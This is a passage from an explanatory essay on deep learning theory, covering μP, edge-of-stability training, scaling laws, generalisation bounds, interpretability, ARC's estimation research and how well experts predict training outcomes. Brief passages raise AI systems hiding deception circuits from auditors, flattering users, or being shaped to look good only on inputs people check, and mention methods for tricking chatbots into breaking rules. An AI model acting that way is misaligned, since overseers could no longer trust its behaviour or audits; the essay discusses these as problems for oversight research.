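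The gap might narrow if networks have a lot in common, because what researchers learned about one model would then apply to many. Simon and colleagues review evidence that networks with different architectures, and even some trained on different kinds of data, represent the world in similar ways, more so as they get larger and better. But the group admits that nobody knows how far the similarity extends, and that the answer depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

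### Doubts about the programme

Many researchers doubt that anyone will ever find such a theory, since capable people have looked for decades. Simon and colleagues answer that the major sciences also took decades, that far more people now work on the problem, and that researchers have only recently had successful networks to measure. They concede that the networks they understand are primitive compared with a large language model. They hope that understanding the basic parts will be useful long before anyone can explain the whole, as knowledge of atoms was.

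Others object that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. In April the group thought it unlikely that AI working in isolation would suddenly solve the problem, and expected breakthroughs to come from scientists working with AI. OpenAI's announcement five months later makes this forecast look less reliable. IBTimes Australia reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. That success may not carry over to deep learning, because people had stated the Navier–Stokes problem exactly and a computer could check the answer, while nobody has yet stated exactly what a theory of deep learning should prove. The group also gave a reply that does not depend on the forecast, which is that people need a theory they can follow if they are to oversee AI systems.

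*Quick paper review*, a more critical response on the online forum LessWrong, argues that Simon and colleagues make a better case that there will be *some* theory than that it will be useful. The reviewer thinks learning mechanics has mainly explained facts that people already knew. The rule for carrying settings from small networks to large ones is a notable exception, but the reviewer says that engineers could also have found it by experiment or from a very simple model, and that engineers the reviewer had asked had not found such theories useful for large language models. Simon, however, told Imbue that the rule was a breakthrough and that people used it a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Neither gives figures, and companies rarely publish such details, so it is hard to say who is right.

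A few days later the reviewer partly relented. After reading more of the literature, they found that the rule came from years of research that had built on its own results and made predictions that experiments confirmed. They still consider a theory of why networks do well on new data, or of which features they will learn, "far from established". Their change of mind fits the standard that Simon and colleagues propose, because confirmed predictions persuaded them and a proof would not have been enough.

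The two sides disagree about how to judge theories that explain only part of a problem. Dmitry Vaintrob, in a comment on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, asks readers to imagine physicists before the Second World War trying to work out whether the sun will destroy the earth. Each of their tools explains only a small part of the problem. He argues that it would be a mistake to give up on them for that reason, because theories explain very little until enough of the pieces are in place.

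The post's author, who also wrote the review, replies that physicists of the time already knew a great deal about the sun. The lines in its spectrum showed what it was made of, and Einstein's equation of mass and energy suggested what powered it. Physicists also had formulas relating a star's mass, brightness and temperature. Deep learning theorists have similar formulas, such as those describing how a network's error falls as its size grows. But they know almost nothing comparable to the sun's composition or energy source, and they cannot say what process inside a network makes it capable.

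Another reader argues that if such sophisticated theories of training explain so little about the leading models, the missing explanation probably lies in the data instead. Mathematicians have shown that no learning method beats guessing on average across every possible way of labelling the data, so a network can succeed only because real data have some structure. The reviewer agrees but points out that the learner matters too, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues also think the field needs theories of both the data and the learner.

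### The biology of a network

A more basic complaint in the same review is that learning mechanics doesn't try to find out what a particular network has learned, and so cannot serve as a rigorous tool for auditing one. Simon and colleagues mostly accept this. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and leave the contents of a trained network to *mechanistic interpretability*, which they compare to biology. Researchers in that field take a trained network apart to find the features it detects and the circuits that combine them. A third kind of study, closer to psychology, deals with a model's abilities, personality and goals.

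The division makes sense because meaning, such as what makes an image a picture of a cat, is hard to put into equations. Simon told Imbue that quantum physics alone is unlikely to explain how a brain thinks, but that explaining why a nerve cell fires requires knowing about atoms.

Interpretability also has to cope with the way networks store information. A network can hold more features than it has neurons, which researchers call *superposition*. Suppose two neurons have to store three features. Each feature can have its own direction on a flat sheet, at 120 degrees to the others:

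A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a feature, the network multiplies the neurons' activity by that feature's two numbers and adds the results. If only A is present, the reading for A is 1 and the readings for B and C are −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero gives the right answer. But if A and B are present together, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings for A and B are each only 0.5, half what they should be. The scheme therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. Neither neuron stands for a single feature, since the first responds to all three and the second to both B and C.

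Researchers try to undo the mixing with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite the activity as a few items from a long list of features. *Quick paper review* argues that simple models of superposition have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading AI company uses methods derived from them in its products. This is also tested calculation. Engineers rely on the method because it works on the networks they have tried.

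Researchers disagree about how far this work can go. Simon and colleagues describe a recent split in the field between an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full scientific explanation of networks, and a pragmatic one, which mostly wants to intervene in particular cases. The ambitious camp can cite OpenAI's small circuit for closing quotation marks, and Amodei's hope for a scan that finds most problems depends on that camp succeeding at least in part. The doubts come from what is already known about large models. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who believe a science of AI is possible, grant that the machinery behind one behaviour might be spread over a thousand places.

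Full reverse engineering also depends on assumptions that nobody has shown to hold in general. Researchers assume that each feature corresponds to a direction, as in the two-neuron example, that only a few features matter at a time, that a circuit occupies a limited part of the network, and that complicated behaviour is built from simpler pieces. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will show when these assumptions hold. Until then, an auditor who finds no circuit for deception cannot tell whether the network has none or has one in a form that the method misses.

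The pragmatic camp does not need a proof. Suppose its researchers find a direction in a chatbot's network that is active when the chatbot flatters users, and suppressing it stops the flattery. They can test that result on thousands of conversations without understanding the rest of the network. But they have to know which fault to look for, and they have to repeat the tests for each new model.

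## What has been derived about neural networks, and whether it held in practice

Simon and the LessWrong reviewer disagreed about how much engineers gain from the rule for transferring settings from small networks to large ones. Researchers have studied this rule in unusual depth. They calculated it, tested it on a large language model, found signs that it works for a different reason than they had thought, and proved a simple case.

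### Why a wider network needs a different learning rate

A layer's *width* is the number of neurons in it. Engineers would like to tune the learning rate on a narrow network, because they cannot afford to train a very wide one again and again. But the best rate for a narrow network may be a bad one for a wide network. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, explain why with a network that has one input, x, and a single layer of n neurons:

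output = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) × x.

Here uᵢ is the weight into neuron i and vᵢ is the weight out of it. With the usual settings, each uᵢ starts as a random number of typical size 1, and each vᵢ as one of typical size 1/√n. One step of gradient descent at a learning rate of 1 adds cuᵢ to vᵢ and cvᵢ to uᵢ, where c depends on the error. The sum then contains a term cuᵢ² for every neuron. These terms average about c and all have the same sign, so they change the output by about cn × x. If c is 0.1, the change is 10x with 100 neurons and 1,000x with 10,000.

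Lowering the learning rate for the whole network doesn't solve the problem, because some parts of a language model, such as the numbers that represent each word, change by the same amount at any width, and a lower rate would leave them almost untrained. The *maximal update parametrisation*, or μP, therefore gives each layer its own starting size and learning rate, and fixes how both depend on the width. In the example, the v's start at a typical size of 1/n, and the learning rate is n times smaller for the v's and n times larger for the u's. The terms in uᵢ² and the terms in vᵢ² then each add up to about c, so the output changes by about 2c × x at every width.

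Practitioners had always guessed the settings of large models from small ones, with inconsistent results. When Yang and colleagues trained ordinary networks on small photographs, the best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten as the width increased from 256 to 8,192. The widest network performed very badly or diverged at the rate that was best for the narrowest. When they used μP, the best rate hardly changed with width.

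Yang and colleagues then tuned a language model with 40 million weights and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7 per cent as much computation as training the large model. The resulting model beat the published GPT-3 model of the same size and was comparable to one twice as large. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the new model used a different method of tracking word positions and higher numerical precision. They had retrained the old model to check for such differences, but later discovered that they had left out the new position method.

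A smaller experiment on translation compares μP with direct tuning more cleanly. On the same computing budget, an engineer could try 5 combinations of settings on the full model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. Yang and colleagues repeated the whole search 25 times. μP did better than direct tuning, with a median score for translation quality of 35.33 against 35.00. Training diverged when they copied the small model's settings without μP. The software's default settings, presumably the product of much earlier tuning, did about as well as μP, scoring 35.40.

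μP still leaves engineers with tuning to do on the small model. It doesn't cover settings that limit memorisation, and Yang and colleagues had only experimental evidence that settings carry over to networks with more layers. They also noticed a puzzle. The small network must be wide enough for its best learning rate to have settled, yet it must still perform much worse than the large one, or nobody would need the large one. The best rate behaves like the block values in a coarse-grained cellular automaton, which follow a simple law while the detail does not. Yang and colleagues could not explain why it settles so early.

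### A proof, and a rival explanation

More than three years later, Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, gave the first proof that the best learning rate settles at a fixed value as the width grows without limit. The proof covers *linear* networks, whose layers only multiply and add, and assumes plain gradient descent and a squared error.

The first training step shows how the argument works. Suppose there is one training example, with the correct answer y. In the limit of great width the network's output starts at zero, and one step at learning rate η changes it to

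ηLky,

where L is the number of trained layers and k is the average squared size of the inputs. The error vanishes when ηLk = 1, so the best rate is 1/(Lk). With ten layers and k = 1, it is 0.1. With the usual settings, Hayou proved that the best rate for this step sinks towards zero as the network gets wider.

Later steps are much harder, because the output depends on η in an increasingly complicated way. Hayou gives no formula for them. The proof establishes only that the best rate approaches some fixed value above zero, assuming the limiting loss has a single lowest point. Language models are not linear, and engineers usually train them with Adam. Hayou tested small non-linear networks trained with Adam and found that the best rate was stable in those too, but the proof does not cover such networks.

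*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumptions behind μP while training language models with up to a billion weights. An update changes a layer's output a lot if it lines up with the layer's inputs, and very little if it points in an unrelated direction. μP assumes that updates line up with the inputs equally well at every width, while the weights, which start out random, line up less well in wider layers. If so, wider networks need smaller updates relative to their weights. Kosson and colleagues found that these assumptions held only briefly, at the start of training. After that, updates and weights lined up with the inputs about equally well at every width, so wide networks needed updates of the same relative size as narrow ones.

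The likely reason is that the theory, unlike practice, lets the width grow without limit while the batch size, the amount of text the program processes in each step, stays fixed. In these experiments a batch contained about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and no layer had more than about 6,000 inputs. Each update then combines the effects of many unrelated pieces of text, which together can outweigh the part of the update that lines up with any one input.

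Kosson and colleagues attribute most of the success to *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Eventually this shrinkage balances the growth that the updates cause. The size of an update relative to the weights is then proportional to √(ηw), where η is the learning rate and w is the strength of the decay. When a network becomes 16 times wider, μP divides η by 16. If w stays the same, the relative update falls to a quarter of its previous size, which is too small for most of the run. If engineers also multiply w by 16, the relative update doesn't change.

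Several groups had already found by experiment that μP works well only with this second form of weight decay, which cancels μP's scaling for most of training. After that cancellation, μP only makes the steps smaller at the beginning, much like *warm-up*, in which engineers start with a low learning rate and raise it. Kosson and colleagues got similar results without μP by using a special warm-up schedule, though the schedule could need tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. An ordinary warm-up did worse, even when it lasted half the run.

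Engineers got a useful recipe from the calculation but had to correct it from experience, and later measurements showed that the original explanation was mostly wrong for long training runs. Developers of leading models have probably adopted the recipe. Kosson and colleagues note that several openly documented language models use variants of μP, that configuration files suggest Grok-2 did, and that the GPT-4 report cites a key paper on it. This supports Simon's view that the recipe mattered in practice, though it doesn't show how much money it saved.

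### Training at the edge of stability

A learning rate η has to be low enough for training to remain stable. On a parabola, the curvature must stay below 2/η, which is 200 at a learning rate of 0.01, and the textbook advice is to choose η accordingly. Cohen and colleagues found that in real networks the curvature depends on the learning rate, whereas the textbook advice treats it as fixed by the task. The curvature climbs during training until it reaches 2/η, then hovers there. When they lowered the learning rate partway through training, the curvature immediately began to climb again until it reached the new, higher limit.

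At the limit, the training loss kept falling over the long run. One might reasonably have expected training to diverge, stall, or jump to a flatter region and stay there, but none of these happened.

A loss with two weights shows how this is possible. Let

loss = yx²/2 + (y − 22)²/2.

For any fixed y, this is a parabola in x with curvature y. The second term is smallest at y = 22. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, so gradient descent cannot rest at the lowest point. Its two updates are

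x ← (1 − 0.1y)x and y ← y − 0.1(x²/2 + y − 22).

When x starts at 1 and y at 15, x shrinks while y drifts up towards 22. Once y passes the limit of 20, x begins to jump between positive and negative values in growing swings. But x² appears in the update for y, so large swings push y back down and the swings shrink again. After a few cycles, y settles at 20 and x alternates between 2 and −2. The swings correct the instability by moving the weights to a place with less curvature.

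Engineers can predict where this run ends without following each jump. The average value of x is zero, and x²/2 must equal 2 to hold y at 20. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) applies the same idea to neural networks. Its *central flow* is a smooth path that accounts for the effect of the swings and that the weights follow on average. Nobody has fully proved that networks stay close to this path, but in experiments it accurately predicted the course of training over long periods.

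The central flow is a good example of a tested calculation with clearly stated limits. It becomes less accurate at high learning rates, and it is generally less accurate for the loss that language models use than for a squared error. It may fail for networks whose formulas have sharp corners, such as those that use the common *ReLU* neuron, which passes on a positive input and turns a negative one into zero. It also takes so much computing that researchers can follow it only for small networks and small datasets. An engineer can use it to understand why a loss curve jumps around, but not to replace trial runs of a large model.

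Proofs have covered much simpler cases. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues constructed a simple function that behaves the same way, and proved that gradient descent ends with a curvature just below 2/η from a large region of starting points. Theorists were still looking for a general account when *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* appeared in June 2026.

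### Scaling laws

The most influential formulas in deep learning, known as *scaling laws*, are fitted to data rather than derived. They relate a model's average prediction error to its size, its training data or the computing power used. Most are power laws, so if a model ten times larger has half as much avoidable error, one a hundred times larger should have a quarter. Researchers train a series of small models, fit the curve and extend it to a model they haven't built. Finzi and colleagues write in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) that this pattern appears "for reasons not yet well understood."

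A fitted law can still show that experienced engineers' judgement is a long way off. As *EfficientLLM* (2025) recounts, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that developors had been making language models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their fit implied that when a model's size doubles, its training data should double too. DeepMind's Gopher, whose builders were among the most experienced people in the field, had 280 billion weights and had trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same computing power to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it performed better than Gopher.

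Predicting a particular ability is much harder than predicting the average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model goes from predicting these tokens badly, with a loss of 3, to getting them all right, its average loss falls by only 0.0003. The model has gained an important ability, but the change in loss would be too small to see on the loss curve.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data on attempts to predict how well larger models would do on specific tasks. These attempts relate task scores to the average loss of smaller models and assume the relationship is linear after a suitable transformation. A straight line fitted closely in only 39 per cent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely.

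Part of the irregularity comes from how people score the tasks, which can make a steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, each with the same independent chance of success, and counts as solved only if all ten are right. When the success rate per step rises from 80 to 90 to 95 per cent, the share of solved problems rises from 11 to 35 to 60 per cent. But *Small-Scale Experiments*, which reviewed this research in August 2026, reports that a careful choice of score removes only some of the irregularity. On some tasks larger models do worse, and on others performance falls and then recovers as models grow.

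*Small-Scale Experiments* also describes a more encouraging result from 2025. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that a model's average loss corresponds to its abilities as long as the training data stay the same, even if developers change the model's size, architecture, hyperparameters or tokenizer. An engineer who keeps the data fixed can therefore use the loss to compare two designs, though developers tend to change the data. The problem that Lourie and colleagues found also remains, because a new, larger model will have a lower loss than any model before it, and the engineer still has to guess how the curve for each ability continues.

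### A proven limit on average error

Since the random-label experiment, theorists have known that a useful guarantee about new data must depend on more than the network and the training method. Finzi and colleagues proved such a guarantee for large language models. It puts an upper limit on the *generalisation gap*, the amount by which a model's average loss on new text exceeds its loss on the training text.

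The basic idea is that a network with a short description cannot have memorised very much. For m independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1, a textbook theorem gives the following limit, which holds with 99 per cent probability for a network that engineers can describe in b bits, using a code they chose beforehand:

gap ≤ √((0.69b + 4.6) / 2m).

Suppose engineers train a model on 20 tokens per weight, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, and compress each weight to 4 bits. Both b and m are then proportional to the number of weights, so that number cancels out. The limit is about √(0.69 × 4 / 40), or 0.26, for a large model of any size.

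Successive words in a text are not independent examples, so language models need a theorem that does not assume independence. Finzi and colleagues derived a limit that depends on the number of weights per token, how much the loss varies from token to token, and how much worse the model gets when engineers compress its weights. The first stays roughly constant when developers follow the Chinchilla recipe, and the other two shrink as models grow, so the limit tightens with size.

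The theorem advances on earlier limits that could not rule out pure guessing. It partly explains why larger models do not simply memorise their data, and it depends on quantities researchers can measure. But developers had already found the Chinchilla recipe by experiment, and the theorem did not improve on it.

The theorem also concerns only how well a model predicts text like its training text. A model has a low loss when it accurately continues a recipe for poison, just as it does with a poem. Determining whether a chatbot will give someone the recipe requires a statement about its answers to particular requests, including requests designed to mislead it. Developers usually train a chatbot further after it has learned to predict text, which can greatly change its answers.

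### Proofs about one trained network

A guarantee about a network's behaviour would have to start from that network's weights. Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using very small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. Each had a single layer, and its task was to find the largest number in a list.

A computer can prove how accurate such a network is on lists of four numbers between 0 and 63 by checking all 17 million lists. With longer lists, there are soon too many to check, and a shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works. For example, if researchers can show from the weights that the network always pays most attention to the larger of two numbers, they may be able to check pairs of numbers instead of whole lists.

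*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which researchers turn their explanation of a network into a program that takes the weights and calculates an accuracy the network is certain to reach. A better explanation gives a higher guaranteed accuracy, a quicker proof, or both. This makes the method a strict test of intuition, because a mistaken explanation will produce a weak guarantee however convincing people find it.

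Gross and colleagues got shorter proofs by using more understanding, but found a serious obstacle. Every explanation is approximate and leaves small errors that follow no pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign. A hundred errors of size 0.01 could add up to 1, even though independent errors with random signs would typically come to about 0.1. A larger network has many more such errors, so the guarantee may become worthless. Gross and colleagues suggested that researchers might have to accept estimates for the typical case instead. They also reported that the proofs had given no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

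### Estimating behaviour without running the network

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on preventing AI systems from pursuing unintended goals, set itself the goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights. As ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains, the estimate should be at least as accurate as one obtained by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing. ARC conjectures that this is always possible with the right explanation of the network's structure.

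The researchers want this ability because random testing rarely finds rare events. Suppose a disaster happens only if three conditions are met, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who could show that the conditions are independent could estimate the chance of disaster at 10⁻¹⁸ from about 3 million runs. Finding one example by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

The estimate has to be deductive. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center says an estimator must never assume that a network's average loss is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs. This rule is stricter than ordinary science, which constantly generalises from samples, because training may have shaped the network to look good on exactly the inputs that people check.

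ARC does not expect people to understand the explanations, which could be as long as the list of weights and just as unreadable, provided that an algorithm can use them. Lillicrap and Kording hold that understanding a network requires a description short enough to think with. Nobody would understand such a network by that standard, but an engineer might still be able to predict its behaviour.

The method has worked best on untrained networks. If a ReLU neuron's input follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average from ten thousand random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006. The Alignment Research Center's algorithm carries averages, spreads and correlations like these from each layer to the next. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, on networks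 with four hidden layers of 256 neurons (about 330,000 weights), the algorithm beat random sampling across a very wide range of amounts of computation, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also sometimes estimate the chance of events too rare for sampling to find. It often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not adapted it to the hardware.

Random weights keep the signals in a wide network close to bell curves. Training creates patterns that break this approximation, and those patterns are what make the network useful. To measure the difficulty, the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, released in early 2026, offers a collection of tiny trained networks as a challenge. The best-studied ones read a list of numbers and give the position of the second largest:

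| Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy | Can researchers estimate the accuracy from the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | Yes, almost exactly |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Yes, about as efficiently as by sampling |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

For the smallest network, the researchers divided the possible inputs into a few regions and worked out the network's output in each. They deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one. The number of regions grows too fast for this to work on the network with 432 weights, so they looked for neurons whose function they could identify. They found one that tracks the largest number so far, and others that compare the latest number with the largest of the rest. Using these ideas, they built a somewhat larger network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But they could not match most of the trained network's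 neurons to those in their own design, and their approximations left errors they could not add up.

These researchers could therefore explain how a network might do the task, and build one that did it better, but they could not derive how well the trained network does it. They said an estimate as good as sampling for a network of this size would be a major breakthrough. They had also made progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained, but had not solved that case by the end of 2025.

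A network's weights might also hide what it does. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If training produced a network like that, studying the finished weights would not help. ARC proposes to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. Engineers can do this because they train the network themselves, but the plan is still mostly an idea. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that the researchers do not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of identifying structure, and says continued failure "will be a huge red flag."

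### Size against detail

These derivations and fitted formulas differ enormously in the size of the systems they have reached and in how specific their conclusions are:

| Kind of argument | Largest system it has reached | Most specific conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| μP (tested calculation) | A language model with 6.7 billion weights, and probably larger commercial ones | The best learning rate and similar settings |
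| Proof of learning-rate transfer | Linear networks, as the width grows without limit | The best learning rate settles at a fixed value |
| Central flows (tested calculation) | Small networks on small collections of data | The average path of the weights |
| Scaling laws (fitted, not derived) | Language models with at least 70 billion weights | The average loss, and the scores on a minority of tasks |
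| Proven limit on the generalisation gap | Large language models | How much worse the average loss can be on new text |
| Compact proofs | Transformers with one layer | A minimum accuracy at finding the largest number |
| ARC's estimates | 32 weights for a trained network, about 330,000 for an untrained one | The average output, or the accuracy on one task |

The arguments that apply to commercial models concern the training process or an average over enormous amounts of text. Engineers can use them to choose a learning rate, divide a compute budget between model size and training data, or forecast the loss. For these tasks, a calculation or a fitted curve has sometimes done better than experience, and Chinchilla is the clearest example.

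The arguments about what a particular network does with its inputs cover only toy networks, and the result is usually an accuracy on a task that a person could describe in one sentence. The GPT-3 model that Yang and colleagues trained with μP has about 200 million times as many weights as the largest trained network in the table that ARC's method can estimate as well as sampling can. The method still fails on the network with 432 weights, about a tenth as many as in Karpathy's program for inventing names.

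## How often engineers' expectations turn out right

Nobody can yet calculate how a large network will respond to a particular request, so engineers have to rely on what they expect. Researchers have checked several kinds of prediction about AI against results, and the success rate varies a lot. Psychologists had worked out the reasons for this before deep learning became popular.

### When experience teaches

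In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, though Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgement and Klein for studying professionals who judge well. The environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the expert must have had the chance to learn its regularities, which normally takes prompt and plentiful feedback. An expert's confidence in a judgement is a poor guide to its accuracy.

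Engineers can need a lot of feedback before they learn from it. If an engineer's yes-or-no predictions are right 60 per cent of the time, it takes about a hundred of them to distinguish that record clearly from chance. Someone who tunes small networks can make ten predictions a day and have the answers within hours, so two weeks are enough. Someone who has helped release twenty large models in ten years may have correctly predicted how twelve of them would behave. That is also 60 per cent, but tossing a coin for each model would do at least as well about a quarter of the time.

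Tuning also comes closer to meeting the first condition. The update rule is the same in every run, and a learning rate that is too high causes similar problems each time. By contrast, what engineers learn about how one large model behaves may not apply to the next, and some faults may go unnoticed for months.

People also often overestimate how well they understand a mechanism. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They asked people to rate how well they understood various devices, explain in detail how the devices worked, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Having to explain something exposes the gap between how well people think they understand it and how well they do. Under de Regt and Dieks's criterion, understanding similarly depends on what people can foresee, not on how well they feel they understand.

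*Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) notes that adults judge their knowledge of procedures and facts much more accurately than their understanding of how things work. If the same is true of engineers, "I know how to get this network to train" deserves more trust than "I know why that works". *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may also overestimate how well they understand things, but the experiments it draws on tested ordinary people.

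### Reading a training run

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how predictable training is. They collected 682 real training runs and gave 11 language models and eight other programs the first 20 per cent of each run, along with its settings, a description and parts of its code. The programs then had to predict the rest of the curve. The results therefore show how regular training is, but don't directly measure how well engineers can predict it.

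Zhao and colleagues scored each forecast against a baseline forecast that the curve will stay where it is. A skill of 0 means doing no better than the baseline, and a skill of 1 means a perfect forecast. On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66, so its errors were typically about a third as large as the baseline's. A curve-fitting program that used no information about the experiment scored 0.62. Runs in which a network learns from rewards have much noisier curves, and there the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter in the main comparison scored 0.13. On sparsely recorded runs that members of the public had uploaded, all the forecasters lost most of their skill.

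No forecaster could reliably predict which runs would fail. As in the parabola example, the loss can fall smoothly even when training is close to diverging, so an engineer who knows very well how normal runs continue may still get no warning before a run fails.

Two kinds of knowledge improved the forecasts. Seeing how related runs had gone cut the error on loss curves by 39 per cent, as one would expect if experience helps. The other kind, knowing what a change to the code does, resembles first-principles intuition. Zhao and colleagues trained a set of networks in which a change took effect only after the visible part of the run, so the early curves did not show its effect. Given a description of the change, the two strongest language models correctly predicted which network would end up ahead in all 36 pairs. Picking whichever network was already ahead worked in 46 per cent of them. This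 was a small test on one set of runs, but it suggests that someone who understands what a change does can foresee its effect without calculating it.

### A trillion weights without a spike

The training of Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, is a good example of working knowledge at its best. The model has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them at a time. Its engineers wanted to train it with Muon, a method that helps a model learn more from each piece of text than the usual methods do, but training with Muon tended to become unstable.

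The trouble was in *attention*, the part of the network that determines how much each word in a text affects the processing of another. The network computes a list of numbers called a query for one word and a list called a key for the other. It multiplies the two lists item by item, adds up the results to get a score, and converts the scores into shares of attention. A word whose score is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times as much attention.

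Very high scores are therefore dangerous. Suppose two words score 1,000 and 990, so the first gets practically all the attention. If a small change in the weights lowers the first score by 2 per cent, to 980, the second gets practically all of it instead. In a medium-sized trial with Muon, scores quickly passed 1,000, according to *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a Chinese commentary on Moonshot's technical report.

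An existing remedy limits the scores after the network has computed them. As *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) explains, this was not enough, because the products of queries and keys had already grown too large by then. Moonshot's engineers went one step further back and shrank the weights that produce the queries and keys. Attention consists of many separate units called heads. Whenever a head's highest score S passed a threshold of 100, the training program multiplied both sets of weights in that head by

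√(100 / S).

If S was 400, this halved both the queries and the keys, which reduced the score to 100. The *Kimi K2* technical report (2025) reports that the model then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss. About one head in eight needed the correction at least once during the first 70,000 steps, and none needed it after that.

The engineers found a quantity that went wrong before the loss did, worked out from the mechanism where to intervene, and tested the intervention on smaller models first. They did not derive any of this from the rules of training. They could watch the scores at every step, so they had the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition.

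Moonshot reported its own success and did not train a second trillion-weight model without the correction for comparison. Others have since made such a comparison on a smaller scale. *DriveZero* (2026), which describes a system for self-driving cars, shows loss spikes without the correction and none with it. But when researchers trained a small language model at three learning rates for *Musec* (2026), Muon diverged at the highest rate with or without the correction.

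### Which of two ideas will work better

Research engineers also have to decide which ideas to try. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested how well experts can do this. They collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, for example two methods of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. Each pair came from a single paper that had compared the two ideas on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the idea that did better on more of them. Wen and colleagues dropped ties and left the results out of their descriptions of the ideas.

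Wen and colleagues compared people with a language model on 45 pairs from five topics in language processing, with 6 to 12 pairs per topic. Five researchers with relevant experience judged the pairs on each topic, spending about nine minutes on each pair. The majority of the five was right about 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 per cent), about what coin-tossing would give. A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could look up older papers, was right about 29 (64.4 per cent).

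The experts seem to have had some intuition in common, but it didn't help them. Each sided with the majority about 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 69 per cent for five people tossing coins. Wen and colleagues also picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the scores, and called their combined accuracy of 60 per cent a ceiling for human performance. If five people tossed coins for nine pairs, the luckiest would on average get about 69 per cent right, or a little less if their guesses overlapped.

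The test may have been unusually hard. Wen and colleagues call the 45 pairs "challenging", though elsewhere they describe them simply as a sample. Their own system correctly judged 77 per cent of the full set of 1,585 pairs, so experts might also do better on the full set. With only 45 pairs, the experts' true success rate could plausibly be from about 35 to 63 per cent. The experts also judged from a written summary, whereas an engineer at work would normally run a quick trial.

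The trained model's success helps explain why the experts did so badly. GPT-4.1 scored 52 per cent on the full set before its special training, in practice no better than chance, and 77 per cent after training on 6,000 outcomes. The outcomes therefore follow patterns that can be learned, but people get little chance to learn them. In an earlier study of 35 new ideas, researchers needed an average of 103 hours to carry out each one. At that rate, someone working 2,000 hours a year would see the results of about 19 ideas in that time.

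Wen and colleagues also tried their system on those new, unpublished ideas. It was right in 21 of the 33 cases that had a clear winner. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is weak evidence. The system also can't explain its choices. When they trained it to write out its reasoning first, its accuracy on published ideas fell to 48 per cent. Its ability is more like a practised hunch than a theory. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes an attempt to train a much smaller model for the same task, in the hope of narrowing the list of ideas before anyone tests them.

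### Forecasts of the whole field

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey, run from 20 November to 20 December 2025, on how quickly AI as a whole will improve. The panel included AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have proven records of accurate forecasting. One question concerned the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of the problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 per cent.

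This is less dramatic than it sounds. A reader commented under the report that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the median expert had expected about two. The reader added that when the survey took place, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, for a total of three different problems.

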